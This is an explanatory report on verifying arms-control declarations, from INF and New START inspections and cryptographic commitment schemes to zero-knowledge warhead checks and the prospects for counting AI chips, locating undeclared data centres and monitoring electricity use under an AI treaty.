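### What a discrepancy proves

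The analysis so far assumes that the inspector never makes a false accusation. In practice, clerks copy numbers wrongly, missiles move between the declaration and the visit, and instruments drift. If each of the 109 checks in the earlier example had a 1 per cent chance of finding an innocent mismatch, an honest state would have a two-in-three chance of at least one.

As with Iraq's denials, what a mismatch means depends on what the observer believed beforehand, and also on how often honest states produce one. Let $p$ again be the earlier belief that the state is cheating, $\beta$ the chance that a cheater produces no discrepancy, and $\alpha$ the chance that an honest state produces one. By Bayes' rule,

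$$P(\text{cheating} \mid \text{discrepancy}) = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

The table assumes that an inspection would expose a discrepancy in 80 per cent of cases if the state were cheating.

| Belief in cheating beforehand | Afterwards, if 10% of honest states show a discrepancy | Afterwards, if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 45% |
| 5% | 30% | 81% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% |
| 50% | 89% | 99% |

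Two governments could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same discrepancy. In the middle column, a government that trusted its partner would raise its estimate of the chance of cheating from 5 to 30 per cent and ask for an explanation. One that started at 50 per cent would reach 89 per cent and might start building missiles.

Reducing innocent errors helps both governments. If only 1 per cent of honest states produced a discrepancy, even the trusting government would reach 81 per cent. New START's detailed definitions and thousands of notices were useful because they reduced such errors. Inspectors who could not identify an object could also ask the hosts to photograph it and attach the picture to their report. The two sides could then discuss it in private in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which the treaty created for such disputes. This second look removes many false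 alarms before they reach a president or a newspaper.

### How the US-Soviet and US-Russian data have held up

The United States and the Soviet Union did not exchange figures in their first arms treaties. The Soviet Union first gave the United States official numbers for its long-range forces in 1979, for the SALT II treaty, but neither side had the right to check the other's numbers on the ground. Regular inspections began with the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors.

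In March 1990, East Germany revealed that it had Soviet SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also turned out to have them. The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239 SS-23s of its own, but had not mentioned the several dozen it had given its allies. It said it had handed them over before signing the treaty and that they carried only conventional warheads. The United States accused it of negotiating in bad faith.

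Inspections of declared Soviet bases would not have found these missiles, because they belonged to other countries' armies. They were discovered because East Germany's communist government was collapsing. Whether the Soviet declaration was incomplete depends on whether the treaty covered missiles that the Soviet Union no longer owned, and a better definition might have prevented the argument. The military effect was small, because there were few missiles and the alliance that held them was dissolving. Bulgaria destroyed the last ones in 2002.

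New START's record was better. The two sides carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. The inspection reports are secret, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. But the State Department found Russia in compliance every year until its January 2023 report, which suggests that inspectors did not find serious falsehoods. Russia complained that its inspectors could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted about a hundred submarine launch tubes and bombers, and the two sides never settled the complaint.

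*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the verification systems for INF, the 1991 START treaty and New START. Weaker systems failed repeatedly, mostly by missing undeclared nuclear plants in states such as Iraq. This record would not include an undetected violation, but Soviet archives and many former officials have been accessible since 1991, and nobody has revealed a large hidden force of long-range missiles.

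The dispute over the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, shows how little detection can achieve. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, so the United States relied on its own intelligence. In 2014, it publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 km, which the treaty allowed for some tests, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range, although neither looked like an obvious violation.

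Russia at first said it didn't know which missile the Americans meant. Later it acknowledged the 9M729 but put its range at 480 km, and in January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign military attachés the missile's container, which could not prove the range. Russia also argued that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this, but sixteen days after the treaty ended it tested such a missile from a similar launcher. NATO governments accepted the American case against Russia, but none of the pressure made Russia give up the missile, which was almost exactly the problem Iklé had described. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, more than five years after its public accusation.

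New START's inspections ended before its data exchanges did. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and also stopped sending data updates and notices. The United States called the suspension "legally invalid", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Washington then withheld its own data and refused Russian inspections in return. Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's limits.

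American intelligence could still detect large changes in Russia's forces but not the small differences that inspectors used to check. In its 2026 report, the State Department concluded that Russia "likely exceeded" the warhead limit towards the end of 2025. It also had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale activity above the limit, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) recounts. The department could not certify that Russia was complying, but did not find that the likely breach threatened American security. By Nitze's standard, satellites and other intelligence were still adequate three years after the data stopped, but someone who wanted to catch every violation would say they had failed, because the department could not be sure whether one had happened.

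New START expired on 5 February 2026, and Russia offered to observe its numerical limits for as long as the United States did. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, point out that these limits mean little without the treaty's definitions, since each side can decide for itself what counts as a deployed weapon. They also discuss press reports of an informal six-month deal to respect the limits. Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, later said he knew of no such deal.

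The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised to talk about nuclear risks. They announced no arms-control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If negotiators do take up arms control again, the last Russian figures they can start from will be for September 2022, and no American inspector has counted the warheads on a Russian missile since March 2020.

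## Ways to make a declaration harder to falsify

Governments have two good reasons not to show inspectors everything. A measurement detailed enough to prove that an object is a nuclear warhead could also reveal its design, and an enemy could use a full list of storage sites to choose targets. When the United States asked North Korea to declare all its weapons, materials and facilities, it was also asking for a target list, which the North could not have taken back if the talks had failed.

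Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a claim without revealing the secret behind it.

### Committing to a list without showing it

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed that a state write its complete declaration at the start but hand over only a *digest* of it. The state calculates the digest with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code, typically of 256 bits. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from a digest to an unknown text or find two texts with the same digest, so the state can keep its declaration secret but can't alter it later without others noticing.

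The proposal arranges many digests in a tree, so that the state can reveal one entry at a time. If the state made only one digest for the whole list, inspectors would need to see every entry to check any of them.

Suppose a state has four storage sites, holding 12, 30, 8 and 50 warheads. It writes an entry for each site with the location, the number of warheads and a long random number, and calculates the digests $h_1$ to $h_4$. It then combines them in pairs, where $H$ is the hash function:

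$$h_{12}=H(h_1,h_2), \qquad h_{34}=H(h_3,h_4), \qquad T=H(h_{12},h_{34})$$

The state publishes only the top digest, $T$. If inspectors later ask about Site 4, the state gives them that site's entry together with $h_3$ and $h_{12}$. The inspectors calculate $h_4$ from the entry, combine it with $h_3$ to get $h_{34}$, and combine that with $h_{12}$. If the result is $T$, the entry was part of the original declaration, and they can count the 50 warheads at the site. They learn nothing about what is at the other three sites.

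If the state now claimed that Site 4 had always held 40 warheads, the altered entry would give a different $h_4$ and the final result would not match $T$. Finding another text with the original digest would take about $2^{256}$ attempts. Preparing two versions with the same digest in advance would still take about $2^{128}$.

The random number keeps inspectors from guessing the contents of an unopened entry. When the state opens Site 3, it has to reveal $h_4$. Without the random number, inspectors who already suspected where Site 4 was could try every warhead count from 0 to 1,000 until the digest matched $h_4$. Each entry also includes a second random number, supplied by the inspectors, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving that number.

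### From four sites to a whole country

For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues would cover the map with a grid of 151,200 points, a little under two kilometres apart from north to south. Every point would get an entry, though they expect only 100 to 200 to contain a site. The tree would have 18 levels, so the state could prove what any one entry contained by handing over just 18 other digests.

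The empty entries are useful too. If an American satellite spots a suspicious tunnel, the United States can name the grid point and ask North Korea to open that entry. If the entry lists a site, inspectors can visit it when its turn comes. If the entry is empty, North Korea has committed itself to the claim that nothing is there, and inspectors can ask for a challenge inspection. Both sides would probably want to limit such requests, because each one reveals to North Korea what American intelligence suspects, and each answer helps the United States map the arsenal.

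Philippe and colleagues note that opening the declaration's entries in random order would give inspectors more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself and begin with sites already known. Suppose it declares 150 sites and 15 of the entries are false. Inspectors who visit 20 sites at random have roughly a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If North Korea chooses the order, it can leave the false entries until last, and inspectors will find nothing wrong in the first 135 visits.

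The state can also reveal an entry in layers, giving the location and type of site first and the number of warheads shortly before the visit. It can make a new commitment at regular intervals and include the previous digest in each one, so that it can't later rewrite its history. Someone could still find a weakness in the hash function, as happened with the older SHA-1. The two sides could therefore each choose a function they trust and combine them so that the result stays secure if either function does.

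### Showing an empty silo to the world

A state could also commit to a list without a treaty partner. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) imagine a state that promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos. It publishes the locations of all 300 silos and the digests of 200 secret entries, each naming an empty silo. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery, selects two entries. The state reveals both, and a further draw picks one of the two silos, which the state must show to be empty the next day. It either leaves the silo's cover open for commercial satellites to photograph, or films the opening live and places a marker beside the silo that satellites can photograph later.

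If the state secretly had 150 missiles, it would have only 150 empty silos to put on its list of 200. If it listed 50 loaded silos as empty to make up the difference, each demonstration would have a 25 per cent chance of selecting one of them, and four demonstrations over two years would have a 68 per cent chance of selecting at least one. Patton and Podvig think the state could not easily avoid detection by emptying silos before each demonstration and refilling them afterwards, because so much activity would be hard to hide.

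The scheme has two weaknesses, though both look fixable. First, the state could list 50 of its empty silos twice. Every silo it opened would then be empty, and the two entries in a draw would name the same silo only about once in 400 draws, a chance Patton and Podvig acknowledge is small. Observers who recorded every opened entry would have an 86 per cent chance of finding a duplicate within ten years, but only if the state never replaced its list, and the scheme allows replacements. Second, a day's notice might give a crew enough time to empty a silo. Patton and Podvig estimate that removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more. A few hours' notice would be safer.

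Cryptography could solve the problem of duplicates. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and a state could use one to prove that all 200 entries name different silos. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose such proofs for a "Warhead Passport", which would track individual warheads, including the shorter-range ones that past treaties left out. They say their system would not need intrusive physical inspections. But such a proof applies only to the data in the passports, so it would still be valid if a state never issued a passport for a warhead.

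### Confirming that a warhead is real

Inspectors at a storage site still need to know what is in the containers. New START avoided this problem by counting conventional warheads on its missiles as well as nuclear ones. Under a treaty that required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would have to check that the warheads were real, since a state might hand over fakes and keep the real weapons.

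One approach is to test a declared warhead for *attributes*, a few agreed properties such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. This is simple, but a state could give up some plutonium to build a fake with the right properties and keep the real warhead.

The other main approach compares each item with a *template*, an object that inspectors already accept as genuine. They might get one by taking a warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it may need to fire. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that every later measurement depends on whether the template is authentic. If the template is fake, any identical fakes will pass.

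Both approaches can produce secret data, so inspections usually rely on an *information barrier*, a device that hides the measurements and shows only whether the item passed. But the warhead's owner has to trust that the device isn't storing the secret data, and the inspectors have to trust that the owner hasn't rigged it to pass everything. Neither side can be sure, because modern chips have millions of parts too small to check with X-rays.

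Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston suggested a way to avoid recording the secret. The host, the state that owns the warhead, secretly loads a detector with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one spot on the detector. The host loads that spot with 700 counts beforehand, and the neutron beam brings the total to 1,000. The host does the same for every other spot, so a genuine warhead produces 1,000 counts everywhere, which is a blank image. A fake that let 400 neutrons through to that first spot would bring its total to 1,100 and leave a visible mark.

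The host could cheat by loading the negative of the fake instead. To prevent this, inspectors require the host to prepare two detectors, then choose at random which to use on the template and which on the item under test. If the item is a fake, the two detectors need different negatives to come out blank, and the random choice will mismatch them half the time. A fake would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version of this test with two photographic films.

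The design stays secret only if the host is honest and careful. If the host submits a fake or loads the wrong negative, the resulting image may reveal part of the design. This gives the host another reason not to cheat, but an honest mistake could also expose design information.

### What the experiments have shown

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a successful test of the main parts of this idea. The researchers compared test objects using neutrons and non-electronic detectors, and never recorded data about the objects. The 2017 experiment used nuclear resonance fluorescence, which can tell isotopes apart. This matters because a fake made with a different isotope of uranium might look the same in an ordinary neutron image.

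*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent experiment. To make the electronics easier to trust, the team built a measuring circuit with no digital parts. It has about 500 components, all large enough to examine one by one, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal from the detector.

The researchers fired pulses of neutrons at a thin sheet of highly enriched uranium, standing in for the template, and at a plate of depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons with an energy of 8.8 electronvolts, which in this set-up reach the detector about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counted only neutrons arriving between 54 and 58 microseconds, and those in a later window, which neither kind of uranium absorbs so strongly. The ratio of the two count rates was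 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted, a difference of six standard errors. An extra layer of uranium in the beam served as a mask. Its composition would be secret in a real inspection, so inspectors could not work out the warhead's contents from the ratio.

This is good evidence that a simple circuit can work, but the test was easy. The targets were flat sheets at opposite extremes of enrichment, and a real warhead has a much more complicated shape. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the circuit with plutonium or with a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape. The neutron source was also unstable, and the main result uses only the two days when it ran steadily.

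Each side would still have to check the equipment. Kowitt and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspectors supply several copies and the host takes apart all but two. If the inspectors supplied ten copies and had rigged two, the chance that both would escape disassembly is 1 in 45. If they had rigged only one, it would escape one time in five, so a host worried about spying might demand more copies.

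Interest in these methods extends beyond the United States, and researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a related zero-knowledge scheme in 2025. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state. (South Africa had dismantled its bombs before inspectors arrived.) No nuclear treaty is known to have used a committed declaration.

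### The missing entry

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, they would not find a warhead that a state had left out. If the state hid 50 warheads in a tunnel and marked that grid point as empty, every entry it opened would still match the digest, and every warhead on the list would match the template. Philippe and colleagues say their scheme helps establish completeness, but it does so through challenge inspections, and someone would have to suspect the tunnel before requesting one. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, had already identified ensuring both correctness and completeness as the challenge for any baseline declaration.

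Committing to a declaration with a cryptographic digest makes it riskier for a state to leave something out, because it has to decide what to hide before it knows what inspectors will ask or what a defector will reveal. If a satellite later photographs an undeclared tunnel, the state can't quietly add it to the original list. But an ordinary written declaration has the same effect. Syria put its first list on paper in 2013, and everyone could see that it kept changing. The digest is valuable mainly for states that would otherwise refuse to declare anything.

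A state could also commit to its inventory now, while its records and witnesses still exist, and open the entries decades later when relations improve. If Iraq had committed to detailed records of its weapons before destroying them in 1991, inspectors would have had better evidence to check in 2002 than fragments and memories.

### Limiting what outsiders can count

Another option is to limit only weapons that outsiders can count for themselves, so that a treaty depends much less on declarations. The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 gave this idea new relevance. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains two sentences on nuclear weapons. In them, the three presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The first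 sentence repeats a statement the three countries made with Britain and France in January 2022. The declaration sets no limits and no timetable.

Limits on warheads would be very hard to negotiate because the arsenals are so unequal. President Trump told Fox News that when China was asked to stop building, it asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has traditionally refused to join arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The association noticed that President Xi did not repeat this condition in Shenzhen, which may hint at flexibility or may only mean that his statement was short. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, had argued the day before that the three leaders could not negotiate warhead numbers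 in a one-day meeting and should aim for principles.

Two days after the summit, Jeffrey Lewis proposed in *The 700 Club* (2026) that each of the three countries pledge to have no more than 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers in total. This was New START's limit, and all three countries are already below it.

| State | Land-based missiles | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Total | Room below 700 |
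|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (September 2022) | 396 | 220 | 43 | 659 | 41 |
| Russia (September 2022) | 310 | about 160 | up to 70 | 540 | 160 |
| China (2025) | 400 | up to 72 | about 20 | about 492 | about 208 |
| China, if every launcher is loaded | 550 | up to 72 | about 20 | about 642 | about 58 |

Lewis argues that the limit would not require any country to dismantle anything, and that satellites can count missiles and bombers without inspectors. Each country would only need to declare which systems count. In late 2009, when an earlier treaty was about to expire, Russia rejected an American proposal for a similar pledge, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors. A pledge without inspections would avoid that problem. Lewis worries that China's growth will push first the United States and then Russia to build more, and that such increases are hard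 to stop once planned. He thinks the limit could allow time for talks.

He concedes that the rules fit China awkwardly. New START's limit of 700 covered only launchers that contained a missile, and many of China's silos are empty. The 400 in the table is the Pentagon's count of Chinese missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* noted that far from all the silos were armed. If Kristensen and colleagues are right about how many silos are loaded, China's total under that rule is only about 400. The difference between 400 and 642 doesn't matter at the moment, because both are below the limit. But if China built another 100 silos, it would be over the limit if all its silos were full and under it if they were empty, and satellites usually can't tell which.

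One option is to count every silo as full. The 1991 START treaty did this, and *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* explains that it kept counting American silos after the United States had retired the missiles in them. But the United States loads only about 400 of its 450 silos. Counting all 450 would raise its total to about 713, so it would have to destroy some silos or break the pledge on the first day. A better model may be New START's second limit, which the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* gives as 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Outsiders could check that number without knowing what was in each silo.

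Even launchers can be hard to count. The Pentagon's and the federation's counts of China's intercontinental launchers differ by 75, which is more than the room China would have under a limit of 700 if all its launchers were full. Mobile launchers are especially hard to count because they can move and spend much of their time in garages. The Chinese H-6N bomber, the other difficult case Lewis mentions, matters less because China has only about 20.

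His other, more serious concession is that the pledge would limit launchers and not warheads, so it would not stop China from moving towards an arsenal as large as the other two. It would also leave out Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's 300 DF-26 launchers. Lewis accepts that it would not be a precise accounting. That seems acceptable for a temporary measure, since a government seeking a large advantage by building more launchers would have to build them in view of satellites. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to verify some of their treaties.

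The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) goes further, proposing that the three countries, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. That promise would address the gap in Lewis's plan, but satellites can't show how many warheads are on a missile. Patton and Podvig suggest a partial remedy for warheads in storage. A state could put heavy barriers with radar reflectors in front of its bunkers, and radar satellites might then detect whether anyone had moved the barriers, even by millimetres. The method might suit Russia well, because it keeps all its non-deployed warheads at a fairly small number of known sites, but researchers still need to test whether satellites can reliably detect that someone has moved a barrier and put it back.

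## Counting AI chips: could an AI agreement start from a true baseline?

An agreement to limit AI would have to limit something inspectors can count. AI models are a poor choice because they are computer files and easy to copy. Most proposals limit the hardware instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them cap the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model, at levels from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$. Governments can't enforce such a cap on chips they don't know about, so the parties would have to begin with a baseline declaration of their AI chips and data centres.

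Inspectors could check that declaration against chip production, much as they can check warhead declarations against fissile material production. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors knew how many chips had left the factories and could account for most of them, they would know roughly how many were missing, even if they didn't know where those chips were.

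AI chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. Staff can count chips one by one, while plutonium can get stuck in pipes. Chips also come from commercial factories that keep invoices. But the nuclear-armed states keep their weapons material at a limited number of government sites, whereas private companies own most AI chips, keep them in many countries and buy more every month.

### Twenty million, and what is missing

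AI chips vary widely in speed, so researchers usually measure computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their world total from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and could assign 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Of the roughly 4.5 million left, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

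Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures as numbers of chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's capacity at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which is therefore about 20 million. China's share, just over 5 per cent, also fits this reading. The number of physical chips would be different, so a treaty would have to specify which number a state should declare.

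Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million with more work, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Their estimate is a judgement, but a reasonable one. The Chinese chips are in the 4.5 million only because Epoch AI doesn't divide them among Chinese companies. Epoch AI thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips in the other 3.36 million. Tesla alone has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents.

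The larger problem is the 15.7 million figure, because nobody followed these chips from the factory to a building. Epoch AI estimates sales mainly from chipmakers' revenue and prices, then divides them among owners using analysts' reports and company spending. Nvidia says that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, but doesn't publish a figure for each. Even for the chips that Google designs for itself, Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million gap is larger than the entire hidden stock that Koopmanschap and Barten are trying to bound. The number of missing chips, like the amount of material unaccounted for at a plutonium plant, is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers.

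Treaty inspectors could produce a much better count than the public one, because a treaty could give them access to TSMC's and Nvidia's records of what they have made and shipped. The public count is closer to SIPRI's warhead estimates, since both show what outsiders can learn without anyone's cooperation.

Outsiders know even less about where the chips are. Epoch AI, which looked only for very large sites, has identified data centres that house about 15 per cent of the total, or 3 million H100-equivalents. The owners of most other chips presumably know where their chips are and could declare them. But inspectors with only public information would have no independent list of sites against which to check most of what was declared.

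The count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, it will be around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The count leaves out chips that manufacturers have made but not sold. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025.

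### What one per cent could train

An error of one per cent would be excellent for an estimate of a nuclear arsenal. For AI chips, one per cent of the 2025 total is 202,000 H100-equivalents. The number of operations they could perform is

$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of H100-equivalents, $r$ is the maximum speed of each, $u$ is the share of that speed that a real training run achieves, and $t$ is the time in seconds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second, using 8-bit numbers. With 40 per cent utilisation, 202,000 H100-equivalents could perform about $1.4 \times 10^{27}$ operations in 100 days. That is more than the highest of the proposed caps. (With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, the result would be about half as large.)

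The table shows the reverse calculation, which is how much hardware a 100-day run would need to reach each cap. It assumes about one kilowatt of power for each H100-equivalent.

| Operations in training | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the 2025 total | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 146 | 0.0007% | 0.15 MW |
| $10^{25}$ | 1,460 | 0.007% | 1.5 MW |
| $10^{26}$ | 14,600 | 0.07% | 15 MW |
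| $10^{27}$ | 146,000 | 0.7% | 150 MW |

A baseline for a cap of $10^{27}$ would therefore have to account for more than 99 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. For a cap of $10^{24}$, it could miss only about seven H100-equivalents in every million. The United States could not account for 2.5 per cent of its plutonium. Chips are easier to count, but probably no inventory of this size could miss as few as seven in a million, so an agreement with a low cap would also need ways to find chips the inventory had missed.

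### Finding data centres that nobody declared

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a large data centre needs conspicuous equipment to get rid of it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably pick out sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main clue is a row of cooling towers beside a building that looks too small to need them. At one megawatt, the cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel. At a tenth of a megawatt, nothing on the outside is distinctive.

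The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test of software that classifies satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one test doesn't establish how small a site analysts could find if they tried harder, and intelligence agencies may already do better.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction at known sites but not well suited to finding unknown ones. Images have helped to check companies' announcements and permits against what they have built. In April 2025 Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. Satellite images from earlier that month showed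 unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August. In Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, although the company's permits were for 15.

Images are less precise about capacity. Epoch AI used the cooling equipment at Colossus to estimate a power capacity of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. An image doesn't show which chips are inside or how many.

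Electricity records are a second source. Data centres draw power day and night, which few other customers do, such as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Only about 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, but perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 are above a tenth of a megawatt, so the list of candidates grows quickly as the size falls.

Customs records can reveal a discrepancy without anyone having to locate a building, because a shipment should appear in the records of both the exporting and the importing country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling, but customs officers in two countries can also classify the same goods differently. The discrepancy is therefore a reason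 to investigate particular shippers, but it doesn't prove how many chips moved.

People may be the best source of information about hidden sites, as they often were for secret weapons programmes. Builders, technicians and suppliers know that a site exists, and several of the proposals would protect or reward those who report one. Inspectors can then visit the suspected sites. Smaller sites need fewer people, so they are also harder to find this way.

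Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody deliberately hides them. They can't rule out that someone could deliberately hide a site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days, a site of that size could perform between $7 \times 10^{25}$ and $7 \times 10^{26}$ operations, well above the two lower caps and below the two higher ones.

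### Watching the electricity grid

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips must exchange data constantly. Newer methods let them split the work among many sites that exchange updates less often, so a large training run would no longer need a large building. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Dan Parshall of the Canary Institute asks whether electricity data could reveal such a network in the United States.

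The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that a cluster could have without being registered under a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Each chip and its share of the server draw about one kilowatt, and cooling adds around 60 per cent, so the site uses about 26 kilowatts. More than 20 American households use that much on average, so a site in an ordinary home is very unlikely.

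A site with its own commercial meter would also stand out. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, and most of those use much less at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had demand nearly as flat as an AI site's. Inspectors could visit the few buildings whose demand matched.

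Electricity companies already find loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they did so at about 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of the network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. This comparison is the same kind of balance that inspectors use for plutonium, but an electricity company can repeat it every hour.

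Parshall is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten, who think that a load of 100 kilowatts can't be picked out among those of millions of ordinary businesses. They look mainly at how much power a customer uses, while he gets more information from how that use varies over the day. His answer is persuasive for a site with its own meter.

Electricity data can't pinpoint a site that shares a meter with a much larger customer. They can only narrow the search, to about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip site, and inspectors have to choose among those at random. The table shows how many visits a year they would need for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years. The last column is more pessimistic because it allows for a wider range of hosts.

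| Operations in the secret run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| $10^{26}$ | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| $10^{27}$ | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

The largest run is the easiest to catch, because it needs the most sites and finding any one of them exposes the run. The US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so the number of inspections needed to catch runs of $10^{26}$ and $10^{27}$ looks feasible. Inspectors might well miss a run of $10^{25}$. Using fewer, larger sites wouldn't help the developer much, because fewer than a thousand places in the country could host a site of 2,048 chips, and 329 inspections a year would be enough to find even one such site.

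Parshall chose two years because better hardware and methods would overtake a run that took longer. At today's pace of progress, the limit would be about four and a half months. The shorter limit should make little difference to the number of inspections needed each year, because a run that has to finish sooner needs more sites, which makes inspectors more likely to find one.

The main calculation assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors missed half of them, they would need about twice as many visits. The study also leaves out power that never passes through the public grid, so its results say nothing about sites with their own generators. (Parshall discloses that AI wrote the appendices and most of the footnotes, which contain many of the technical details.)

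More importantly for a treaty, the study assumes that nobody has falsified the electricity data. That is reasonable when the American government is looking for a private company that has broken the law. But a government that hides chips itself may also control the electricity companies, in which case its grid data would need checking like any other declaration. Satellites are less precise, but a rival state can operate them without permission.

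### How far to trust estimates for China

Any serious agreement would have to include China, and outsiders know much less about China's computing capacity than about America's. The US Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's data on large AI clusters but warns readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

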